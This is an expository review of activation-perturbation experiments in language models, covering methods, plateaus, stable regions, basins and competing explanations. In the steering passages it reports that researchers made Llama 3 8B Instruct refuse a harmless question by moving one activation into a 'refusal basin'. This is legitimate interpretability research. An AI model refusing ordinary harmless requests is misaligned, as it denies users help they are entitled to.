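# Perturbing the hidden activations of neural networks to find out which directions matter

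## How an activation is perturbed and the effect measured

Activation perturbation is an experimental method in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. Most of the work so far concerns language models. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called an activation, to the next. In a perturbation experiment, a researcher stops the computation partway, changes the activation slightly, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the output changes. Some perturbations change the output a lot, while others of the same size have almost no effect. If the output depends strongly on one kind of perturbation, the later layers probably use the quantity it altered, and researchers hope to find such quantities this way.

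### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both layers add their output to the current vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this running sum, called the residual stream, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last block, a final matrix converts it into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for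 the next token.

Here, "activation" means the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position. It has a few hundred coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 768. A single coordinate means little by itself, because one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, and change all the coordinates without changing the model's behavior. The object of study is therefore a direction, meaning a unit vector along which one can move an activation. There are infinitely many directions, so finding the ones that matter requires a method.

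### Features as directions

Most of this research assumes that a feature, a property of the input that the model itself represents and uses, corresponds to a direction. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, write the assumption as

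$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $x$ is the activation, $b$ a constant vector, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ the strength of that feature on this input. If the formula holds, then turning up one feature and leaving the rest alone just means moving $x$ along $d_i$.

The term "feature" is harder to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admit is slightly circular. Perturbation experiments avoid part of the problem, since one can measure sensitivity along a direction before deciding whether it is a feature.

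Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, so a model can represent extra features if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks like faint activity in many others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks, one of which arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions once the features were rare enough. The evidence for superposition in large language models is still indirect.

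Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are two other tools for finding features. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the activations. Because it changes nothing in the model, its success is only correlational evidence. It shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary direction is a candidate feature.

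### One experiment, step by step

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, wanted evidence about features that did not depend on a training dataset, as the dictionary of an SAE does. Their interim report from Apollo Research, a London safety organisation, sets out a procedure that later experiments have mostly kept:

1. Take a short text (ten tokens of web text, in their case) and run GPT-2 small on it normally. Store the activation at the last token position in two places: the perturbation layer, here just before the second of the model's twelve blocks, and the readout layer, here after the final block. Store the next-token probabilities as well.
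2. Choose a direction and a size, and compute the changed activation.
3. Run the model again on the same text, but overwrite the activation at the perturbation layer with the changed one. The remaining layers then compute from the new vector.
4. Compare the readout of this second run with the stored one.
5. Increase the size and repeat, until there is a curve of effect against size. Then do it all again for other directions and other texts.

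Perturbing only the last position is simpler because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change at the last token can affect only the prediction at that token. Lee and Heimersheim instead perturb every position of a 128-token sequence at once. This yields far more data per run, but the prediction at each token then also reflects the changes made at all earlier tokens.

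A curve from a single text can be atypical, so experimenters combine curves from many texts. Lee and Heimersheim take the mean over roughly two million tokens. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, take the median over 30 five-token prompts, because the absolute size of the response varies a lot between prompts.

One can also summarize a curve with a single number, either the effect at a fixed perturbation size or the perturbation size needed to reach a fixed effect. The second is often more informative because many of these curves stay flat at first and then climb steeply, so a comparison of two directions at one fixed size may fall on the flat part of both curves.

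### Adding a vector or rotating the activation

The simplest way to change an activation is to add something to it:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ is the length of the perturbation, so the activation moves a distance of $\alpha$. Steering uses the same arithmetic, but its purpose is to change what the model writes. For instance, adding a fixed vector can make the model refuse a harmless request.

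Addition changes the length of the activation $x$ as well as its direction. A random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions is almost perpendicular to $x$, so by Pythagoras a push of length $\alpha$ gives a new length of about $\sqrt{\|x\|^2 + \alpha^2}$. For example, an activation of norm (length) 80 that receives a perpendicular push of 54.7 ends up with norm 96.9. This change in length does little harm unless the push is very large. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, first tried straight lines and found that at the far ends, where the vectors are huge, a block of layers did little more than add a constant. That part of the line was uninformative, so they switched to circles.

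Moving on a circle, or more generally on a sphere around the origin, means rotating the activation towards the chosen direction while its length stays fixed:

$$x' = \cos\theta \; x + \sin\theta \; \|x\| \; d_\perp$$

The vector $d_\perp$ is $d$ minus its component along $x$, rescaled to length one. Since $x$ and $d_\perp$ are perpendicular, the squared length of $x'$ is $\|x\|^2(\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = \|x\|^2$, the same as that of $x$. The angle $\theta$ replaces $\alpha$ and runs from 0°, which leaves the activation unchanged, to 180°, which negates it.

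Rotating an activation $x$ by an angle $\theta$ moves it a distance of $2\|x\|\sin(\theta/2)$, the length of a chord of a circle with radius $\|x\|$. Rotating an activation of norm 80 by 40° therefore moves it $2 \cdot 80 \cdot \sin 20° \approx 54.7$, the same distance as the push in the example above.

Rotation adds a component along $d_\perp$, but it also shrinks the activation's component along its original direction. After a 40° rotation, the original component has fallen from 80 to 61.3, a loss of nearly a quarter, and the new component along $d_\perp$ is 51.4. At 90° the original component is gone. At 10° it shrinks by only 1.5%, so small rotations are close to pure additions, but the effect of a large rotation always combines the effects of adding the new component and losing some or all of the old one.

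In practice, adding a vector and rotating the activation differ less than one would expect from the formulas, because of layer normalisation. Each layer in a transformer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so its output depends mostly on the input's direction. In terms of direction, the perpendicular push of 54.7 is a rotation of about 34°. The remaining difference is that a longer residual stream vector dilutes whatever later layers add to it. Heimersheim and Mendel ran both versions and got qualitatively similar curves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate by default, to separate the effect of direction from that of magnitude, and reached the same main result with addition.

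A variant is to interpolate between two activations from real text, so that both ends of the path are activations the model normally produces. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) does this after the first layer and measures how the output changes along the path. The point a fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to $y$ is $x + t(y - x)$, so interpolating is the same as adding a multiple of the direction $y - x$ to $x$.

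### Measuring the effect

The usual measure at the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities $p$ and the perturbed ones $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens and a perturbation shifts their probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4). The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 - 0.139$, or about 0.23 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.31 nats for the same shift. Lee and Heimersheim put the original distribution first.

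The same two-token vocabulary helps with interpreting published values. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports divergences of 0.047 and 0.052 nats for two quite different interventions at an early layer. A divergence of 0.05 corresponds to the more likely token's probability falling from 0.9 to about 0.78. Heimersheim and Mendel use 0.5 as their threshold for a real change in output, which corresponds to the same token falling from 0.9 to about 0.425. These are only rough equivalents, since a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but they show that 0.05 is a small change in the next-token prediction and 0.5 is a substantial one.

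KL divergence suits a search for directions because it compares the whole output distribution and requires no prior guess about which tokens should change. However, it also picks up irrelevant changes. For a specific question, such as whether the model will answer "Paris" or "Rome", Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the difference between those two logits. Next-token KL also covers only one prediction, so it can miss a perturbation that leaves the next token unchanged but alters the paragraph that follows.

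The other two measures compare the perturbed and original activations at a late layer. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores their lengths. If a perturbation doubles the late-layer vector, the cosine distance is zero, but the L2 distance equals the original vector's norm.

Because the residual stream is a running sum, L2 distance has a natural reference point. If an added perturbation of length 10 didn't change anything the later layers computed, the distance at the readout would be exactly 10. A larger distance means that the layers in between amplified the change, and a smaller one means that they partly cancelled it. You can't tell from L2 or cosine distance whether the difference matters for the output, since two activations can be far apart and lead to the same next word. That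 is a good reason to compute KL as well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use L2 distance by default and repeat their analysis with cosine distance and KL.

### Experiments that change something else

Researchers also perturb a model's input text. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), for example, covers experiments that substitute or shuffle tokens and then track the effects on activations and outputs. This design is right for studying how garbled text affects a model, but it is imprecise for studying directions, because tokens can only be replaced whole and any edit to the text changes the activations in many directions at once.

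Perturbing the weights changes the model itself. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) fine-tune a language model on a single altered example, teaching it to produce "glam" in place of "duck" in "A duck quacks", usually in one to five training steps. They then measure whether "glam" also becomes more likely in place of "duck" in other sentences, such as "The duck led her ducklings" or sentences where "duck" is food or an action. They call this an adversarial tracer, by analogy with injecting a dye. In one test on the suffix "-er", the pattern of spread in RoBERTa-large separated words like "teacher" from words like "taller" with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A copy of the network with random weights scored 0.52. The method doesn't assume that features are directions, so it also cannot identify which direction in an activation carries the distinction. The altered weights affect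 every later input, whereas an activation perturbation lasts for one run.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the model with the activation from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation pasted in, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it does, that layer and position carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Whatever the prompts have in common, such as being English sentences about a location, stays fixed and so doesn't contribute to the change. Ablation, an older technique that overwrites an activation with zeros, has no such control and disturbs everything the activation held.

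The result depends on which prompt supplies the activation and which receives it. Pasting an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting from a corrupted run into a clean one tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Suppose an output requires both component A and component B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the output. If either component is enough on its own, restoring A alone recovers the output and corrupting A alone has no effect.

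That last case also applies to perturbation, which likewise starts from a clean run and disturbs it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that take over when the usual ones fail, and cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. So a weak response to a perturbation may mean that the later layers don't use the direction, or that they can reach the same answer another way.

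Patching and perturbation both overwrite an activation and then run the rest of the network. Patching inserts a complete activation that the model computed for some other text, and is mostly used to find *where* in the network a piece of information is located. Perturbation moves the existing activation by a chosen amount in a chosen direction, and is used to find *which* directions matter at a given place. Interpolation connects the two, because moving from $x$ all the way to $y$, at $t = 1$, is a patch.

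### What the experimenter has to decide

Every perturbation experiment requires choosing the layer to perturb and the layer to read out, the token position, the size and direction of the perturbation, and the measure of its effect. Three of the experiments above differ in most of these choices.

| | Heimersheim and Mendel | Lee and Heimersheim | Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |
|---|---|---|---|
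| Model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-9B, then five others |
| Perturbation layer | before the second block | layer 6 | layer 2 |
| Position | last token | all tokens | last token |
| Movement and size | addition up to the activation's own norm; rotation from 0° to 180° | addition, length 0 to 101 | rotation, up to the angle where the response crosses a threshold |
| Measure | KL at the output; L2 and cosine at a late layer | KL at the output; L2 at layer 11 | L2 at the second-to-last layer; cosine and KL as checks |

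In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the metric and the way of corrupting the prompt in patching experiments and found that these choices could change the conclusion. There is no reason to think perturbation experiments are less sensitive to such choices.

Researchers commonly perturb an early layer and measure the effect at a late one, so that as much of the network as possible can respond to the change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure one layer before the end because the last residual stream layer is known to behave atypically. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues also delete the surrounding text except for a start marker, which leaves almost nothing for attention to act on and isolates the MLP layers.

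The length of a perturbation needs to be compared with something, such as the typical distance between two real activations or the norm of the activation. The typical distance is about 50 at the early layer that Heimersheim and Mendel used and 81.59 at layer 6 in Lee and Heimersheim. Norms can differ considerably between layers. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a steering study, the mean norm falls from 410.8 at one layer to 285.2 at the next, so an addition of length 100 would be 24% of the activation at the first and 35% at the second. The study therefore gives perturbation sizes as fractions of each layer's norm, from 0.23 to 1.39, and uses the largest, which exceeds the activation itself, only to mark where the output breaks down. It is safest to test a wide range of sizes. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses 14 strengths between 0.3 and 128.

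The direction of the perturbation is the choice with the most room for error. It can be random, the difference between two activations, a column from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or the average difference between activations on prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". A large effect along any of these is hard to interpret without knowing how large an effect a perturbation of the same size would have in another direction.

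## Why small perturbations often change almost nothing

The most consistent result of perturbation experiments is that a short push in a random direction usually leaves a language model's output almost unchanged. The output changes only when the push passes a certain distance, and then it often changes abruptly. The flat region around a naturally occurring activation is called an activation plateau. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found plateaus in more than a dozen models, from GPT-2 small to models with nine billion parameters, but they have not agreed on the cause.

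### The plateau in GPT-2 small

Part of the flatness comes from measuring the effect with KL divergence. This divergence is zero without a perturbation and is never negative, so its curve starts at a minimum, and every smooth curve is flat near a minimum. For a small perturbation of length $\alpha$, the divergence grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so halving the length cuts the divergence to about a quarter. A flat start on a plot of KL divergence therefore means little unless the curve for a comparable perturbation starts less flat.

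Heimersheim and Mendel took real activations of GPT-2 small and random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, then rotated both in random directions. When they started from real activations, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, but it rose immediately when they started from random vectors. The built-in flatness of KL divergence applies to both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

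A rotation of 40° moves an activation a long way. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical norm of about 56 at the same layer, so a 40° rotation moves an activation by about 38. Two unrelated activations at this layer are typically 40 to 50 apart. A move in a random direction can therefore be almost as long as the distance to the activation of a completely different text and still have little effect.

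Giglemiani and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 1,000 perturbations from each kind of starting point. They measured L2 distance after the final layer because they found that KL divergence hides the shape of the plateau. For short pushes, L2 distance normally grows in proportion to the push, so it doesn't automatically start flat. Reaching a distance of 20 took more steps from real activations than from random vectors or artificial activations assembled from SAE directions. On these plots the plateau is a gentle slope followed by a steep one, so "plateau" slightly overstates the effect.

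Heimersheim and Mendel warned that their result might have a trivial explanation. GPT-2 might simply behave strangely on vectors unlike any it computes from text, such as a random starting vector. Its erratic response there may be unrelated to any mechanism that protects real activations.

### Stable regions and their boundaries

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak and colleagues avoid random starting points by interpolating between the activations of two real prompts. They run the first prompt 50 times, each time patching in a different point along the path at the last token. The fraction of the way from the first prompt's activation to the second's is $\alpha$, and the effect $d(\alpha)$ is the L2 distance between the patched and original residual streams after the last layer. Dividing by $d(1)$ makes every curve run from 0 to 1, and a network that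 responded evenly along the path would give a straight line.

For some pairs of prompts, the curve is far from straight. In one pair, the prompts are the same unfinished sentence about a house, except that one ends with "was very" and the other with "was in". The small model Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. Along the path between them, the output hardly changes, then jumps, then hardly changes again. The difference between the logits of the two predicted words follows a similar curve, so the prediction switches at the jump. For prompts with nearly the same meaning, such as a "cloud of mist" and a "cloud of dust" rising from an old book, the curve is close to straight.

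Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream divides into stable regions, with similar prompts in the same region and dissimilar ones separated by a boundary. The straight curves are weaker evidence for this than they look, because two prompts in the same region should produce nearly the same output, and dividing by $d(1)$ scales even that small difference up to 1.

The team also ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books through OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In both families, the jump was steeper in the larger models. OLMo's developers publish copies of the model saved during training, so the team could watch the jump develop. The curves were close to straight with random initial weights and became steeper during training. The steepening levelled off earlier in the 1B model than in the 7B model. Maps of a two-dimensional slice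 through three real activations show a smooth blend of colours at the start of training and patches of solid colour with sharp edges later. In a few of these maps, one region appears to split into two.

A randomly initialised transformer has the same attention layers, nonlinear hidden units and normalisation as a trained one, but its curves are nearly straight. The architecture alone doesn't produce stable regions, so the model must learn them during training.

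Whether the regions follow meaning is less clear. When Janiak and colleagues sorted pairs of book passages by how steep the jump was, the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently had the same last token and the pairs with the steepest had different ones. The passages in one gentle pair end in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which share little besides the word "the". After a single layer, an activation probably still contains mostly information about its own token, so these regions may depend more on which token comes last than on what the passage means. Interpolating after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where more context has entered the activation, gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump in the middle.

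Stable regions are also much larger than the polytopes described in earlier theory. If each hidden unit of a network is either off or linear, the network divides its input space into polytopes, which are flat-sided cells inside which it computes a single linear function. At least one unit switches on or off at each crossing between polytopes. Janiak and colleagues compared the two ends of paths that crossed only one stable-region boundary and found that hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had typically switched. This undercounts the polytopes crossed, because it covers one layer and misses any unit that switches and then switches back. Modern language models use smoothed units, so their polytopes are only approximate, but the gap in size is too large for that to matter.

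Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Google's Gemma models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using rotations at an early layer, so whether Gemma shows them may depend on the model version or the method.

### Which layers produce the plateau

Experiments of this kind treat the whole stack between perturbation and readout as one block. In 2025 Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim took the stack apart in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and Finlayson and colleagues build on what they found. They interpolated between prompts that differ only in the last token, keeping to a curved path so that the norm didn't dip in the middle, and measured the relative distance

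$$d = \frac{\|y - y_A\|}{\|y - y_A\| + \|y - y_B\|}$$

where $y$ is the result of the interpolated run and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the results for the two original prompts. The value is 0 at the first prompt, 1 at the second, and 0.5 at any point equally far from both. If $y$ is a distance of 1 from $y_A$ and 9 from $y_B$, then $d = 0.1$. Since $d$ depends only on this ratio, two quite different results can share a value.

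Measuring $d$ at each later layer showed that no single layer creates the plateau. Each one flattened the ends of the curve a little more and sharpened the jump. Moving the perturbation to a later layer, with the measurement fixed at the end, weakened the effect. To separate depth from distance, another test moved the perturbation and the measurement together, with a constant gap between them. The number of layers in between mattered most, although early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones did.

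A weak effect in each layer can compound quickly over many layers. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer maps a relative distance $d$ from the first prompt to $3d^2 - 2d^3$, an S-shaped curve. A point that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.104, then 0.030, then 0.003, so after three layers it is almost back at the first prompt. A point that starts at 0.45, close to the boundary at 0.5, is still at 0.34 after three layers. Thirty such layers would produce two flat regions with a sharp transition between them.

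To find out which part of each layer was responsible for the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one component at a time, replacing its output at every layer with its average over all the interpolation steps. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention layers changed the curves only slightly. Attention could have produced plateaus too, because its scores pass through a softmax, which flattens out when one score is far above or below the rest.

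Layer normalisation was another possible explanation. The norm of the residual stream dips near the boundary, and rescaling a shorter vector to standard size magnifies any change to it. However, a version of GPT-2 Large with its layer normalisation replaced by a linear operation gave almost the same curves. That version was made by further training the ordinary model, so the remaining layers could have learned to do what normalisation used to do. A model trained without normalisation from the start would be a cleaner test.

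Inside the MLPs, sensitivity to small changes in the input peaked at the plateau boundary. Hidden units also switched on and off moderately more often there. A stable region may therefore contain a great many polytopes, packed most tightly along its edge. All these results come from one model and mostly from worked examples, and some pairs of prompts showed no plateau.

### Basins and barriers in newer models

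Finlayson and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for the same structure in Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with seven or eight billion parameters. They rotate an activation $x$ all the way around a circle, from −180° to 180°, and send every point on the circle through a block of a few consecutive layers. The result is a closed loop $\eta(\theta)$ in the space of later activations. They then compute two quantities along the loop:

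$$\text{norm growth} = \frac{\|\eta(\theta)\|}{\|x\|}, \qquad \text{speed} = \left\|\frac{d\eta}{d\theta}\right\|$$

Norm growth is the factor by which the block lengthens the vector. Speed is how fast the output moves as the angle changes. If dots were equally spaced around the original circle, the block would bunch them where speed is low and spread them where it is high. The paper calls a stretch of low speed between two peaks a basin, which corresponds to a plateau observed over a few layers. Real activations lie in basins, with peaks on either side at roughly 90°.

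For comparison, the team made three kinds of synthetic activation. Norm-matched vectors have realistic lengths but random directions. Gaussian vectors have the mean and covariance of real activations, as do Heimersheim and Mendel's random vectors. Shuffled vectors take each coordinate from a different real activation.

The norm-matched vectors were easy to tell apart from real activations, since they didn't sit in a region of low norm growth at all. Gaussian and shuffled vectors did. In the middle of that region, though, real activations often lie on a small bump where the norm grows slightly more, and the synthetic ones lack this bump. At many layers they even shrink, which is odd. If a block adds an update $c$ to the residual stream, the new squared length is

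$$\|x + c\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2\,x \cdot c + \|c\|^2$$

An update perpendicular to $x$ makes the middle term zero, so the vector gets longer. The vector shrinks only if $x \cdot c$ is below $-\|c\|^2/2$, so the update must point partly against the activation. In a space of thousands of dimensions, this almost never happens by chance.

Norm growth alone can therefore separate real from Gaussian activations. The paper measures this separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real activation has a higher value than a randomly chosen Gaussian one, where 0.5 is chance. At the best of the 13 to 15 layers listed for each model, AUROC is 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. Separation is much weaker at some other layers. Qwen scores 0.690 at layer 16, and at the last layer listed for each model, Llama scores 0.555 and Qwen 0.478.

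Speed along circles drawn through two activations and sent through several layers separated real activations from synthetic ones, though speed at a single activation did not. Between two real activations, speed rises to a peak that the authors call a velocity barrier, which means the layers push the two apart. Two synthetic activations generally lie in one shared basin with no barrier between them, and the layers leave them together. On new samples of 128 pairs, barrier height distinguished real from synthetic activations with AUROCs from 0.938 to 0.996 across the three models and both kinds of synthetic vector.

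Gaussian vectors have a basin here, but they had no plateau in the experiment on GPT-2 small. The results may not conflict, because the two studies differ in the models, in the depth of the perturbation, and in whether the readout comes a few layers later or at the end of the network. Giglemiani and colleagues, who also used GPT-2 small, found plateaus around random vectors, though less distinct ones. Since flat regions also occur elsewhere in both models, real activations are probably distinguished by how wide and how separate their flat regions are.

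### Steering as a move between basins

If real activations lie in separate basins, then steering should work by carrying an activation across a barrier into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They mapped the basins along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and found that activations from normal answers fell in one basin and activations from refusals in another. When they asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation at only the first token of its answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, whereas steering usually applies a weaker push at every token.

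In one test, researchers subtracted the mean activation of English Wikipedia text from that of Chinese text at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding this difference to an English activation often makes the model continue in Chinese. The same direction has two basins, and the output switches script between them. Steering with a fixed strength should therefore fail whenever it moves an activation too far or not far enough. The adaptive method instead computes the speed along the direction for each activation and stops at the deepest minimum in the neighbouring basin.

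The table gives the percentage of cases in which the most probable next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. Tokens that could belong to any language count as neither. The team tuned the fixed strength on 1,000 other activations from English Wikipedia. For the oracle, they tried different strengths on each test case and used the best one.

| Steering strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text | Chinese, other web text |
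|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2 | 59.2 | 18.7 | 58.6 |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2 | 68.1 | 8.2 | 74.8 |
| Adaptive | 10.6 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 77.9 |
| Oracle | 4.4 | 79.1 | 3.9 | 82.4 |

The paper's headline figures, 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones, are relative changes on the other web text. On Wikipedia, the gain over a well-tuned fixed strength is about one percentage point, and the oracle is still ten points ahead on Chinese tokens. The practical improvement is small. The result matters more as evidence that the basins are related to what the model writes, because the method finds a good strength using only their shape, not the model's output.

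### Competing explanations

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory about error correction. A network that computes with features in superposition needs to suppress the interference between them. They estimate that a real activation contains around 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random perturbation adds a little to thousands of inactive features. If later layers don't respond to a feature until it passes a threshold, the perturbation has no effect until it is large.

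Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour this theory but concede that plateaus might have other causes. For example, training may have made the network generally robust, so that it gives similar outputs for nearby activations. In that case, plateaus carry no information about features.

They also raise the possibility that activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The layers might map anything slightly off the surface back onto it. Random pushes would then have little effect, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions points almost entirely off such a surface. This idea has a precedent in image classifiers. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) moved the input of a digit classifier along an ellipse through three training images of different digits. Sensitivity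 was low near the images and higher between them, where the input was a blend of digits. For comparison, they also used an ellipse through three images of the same digit, whose blends look more like real digits.

The remaining candidate explanation is that plateaus are the regions between decision boundaries, where a network's answer changes. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a network's hidden layers enlarge or shrink small patches of the input space. In very wide networks with random weights, the magnification depends only on distance from the origin. After training on classification, networks stretched the space along the decision boundaries, both in simple two-dimensional tasks and in deeper networks trained on images. This leaves the interior of each class comparatively compressed, so it looks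 like a plateau.

All four explanations describe something learned, so the absence of stable regions in untrained models doesn't help to choose between them. The fact that MLPs produce the plateaus doesn't either, since an MLP could implement any of the four.

A perturbation may change little because later layers remove it or because they carry it along unused. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracks an injected vector through later layers and finds that the cosine similarity between the perturbed and normal residual streams climbs back towards 1. This is weak evidence of removal, because the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so a perturbation of constant size would shrink relative to the total without any correction. But the remaining amount of the injected vector also decays exponentially, which this growth can't explain, so the layers do cancel the perturbation. *Transformer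 Dynamics* (2025) found that recovery depends on depth. After the experimenters moved the residual stream to a new position at layer 7, 15 or 23, it returned fairly reliably towards its usual path, but after a move at layer 31, the second-to-last, it often ended up far away. This would be expected if every layer corrects a little, but it doesn't distinguish between error correction, general robustness and a return to a manifold.

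A better-documented correction mechanism does not explain plateaus. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly cancel what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For unrelated vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, even −0.1 would be a six-sigma event. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. But the effect is absent from GPT-2 and Phi, where Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions, and present in Gemma, where they did not. And it involves both attention and the MLPs. Both phenomena have been called error correction, but the correction between layers is not evidence that plateaus correct errors.

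There is also evidence against taking the word "basin" too literally, as a place where activations settle. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) looks for residual stream directions that a layer's update would leave unchanged. Of 111 candidates in four GPT-2 and Pythia models, 91 were saddles, which attract nearby points along some directions and repel them along others, and only nine were true attractors. Plateaus can still form without attractors if the layers compress most directions for as long as the computation lasts. The saddles are also consistent with a plateau's width depending on the direction of the push.

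The jump coincides with a switch in the predicted word, which supports the decision-boundary account, but some of this agreement is unavoidable. As Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out, a network's output must be sensitive near a decision boundary for the network to classify the points on both sides correctly. Probabilities also saturate, so a confident prediction hardly changes when its logits do. This problem doesn't affect the plateaus in L2 distance between hidden activations or the peaks of sensitivity inside the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. Both look much like the stretching found in image classifiers. But error correction with a threshold would produce the same pattern, because a feature that crosses its threshold can also change the prediction.

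The contrast between real and synthetic activations also fits several explanations. Gaussian vectors match the mean and covariance of real activations, so the layers must respond to structure that those statistics don't capture. The error-correction theory requires activations to be sums of a few features, and a Gaussian vector is not. But a Gaussian vector also lies off any curved manifold and outside the region where training could have made the network robust. Decision boundaries could also explain why there are no barriers between synthetic activations. If these activations mostly lead to the same vague prediction, there is no boundary to cross between them. Comparing the predictions for each pair would test this.

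The explanations differ in how plateau width should depend on direction. If the plateau comes from error correction in superposition, it should be narrower along the model's own features than along mixtures of them, and the same directions should stand out whatever text the activation comes from. If activations lie on a curved manifold, the directions that matter could change from one activation to the next. General robustness gives no reason to expect either pattern, so a test needs to compare plateau widths across many directions and many texts.

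## What makes a direction sensitive, and compared with what

Almost any direction will change a model's output if the perturbation is large enough, so calling a direction sensitive means little without a comparison. A direction is sensitive relative to a baseline if a perturbation along it changes the output more than one of the same size along the baseline direction. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. In 2024, one result seemed to show that real activations point along sensitive directions, but it nearly disappeared two months later, when one of its authors helped test it against a better baseline.

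### Two ways to score a direction

Let $R(\alpha, d)$ be the effect of a push of size $\alpha$ along direction $d$, usually the mean or median over many texts. The score can be either $R$ at a fixed size or the smallest size that reaches a fixed effect $T$:

$$\alpha^*(d) = \min\{\alpha : R(\alpha, d) \ge T\}$$

On this score, $d$ is more sensitive than a baseline direction $b$ if $\alpha^*(d) < \alpha^*(b)$.

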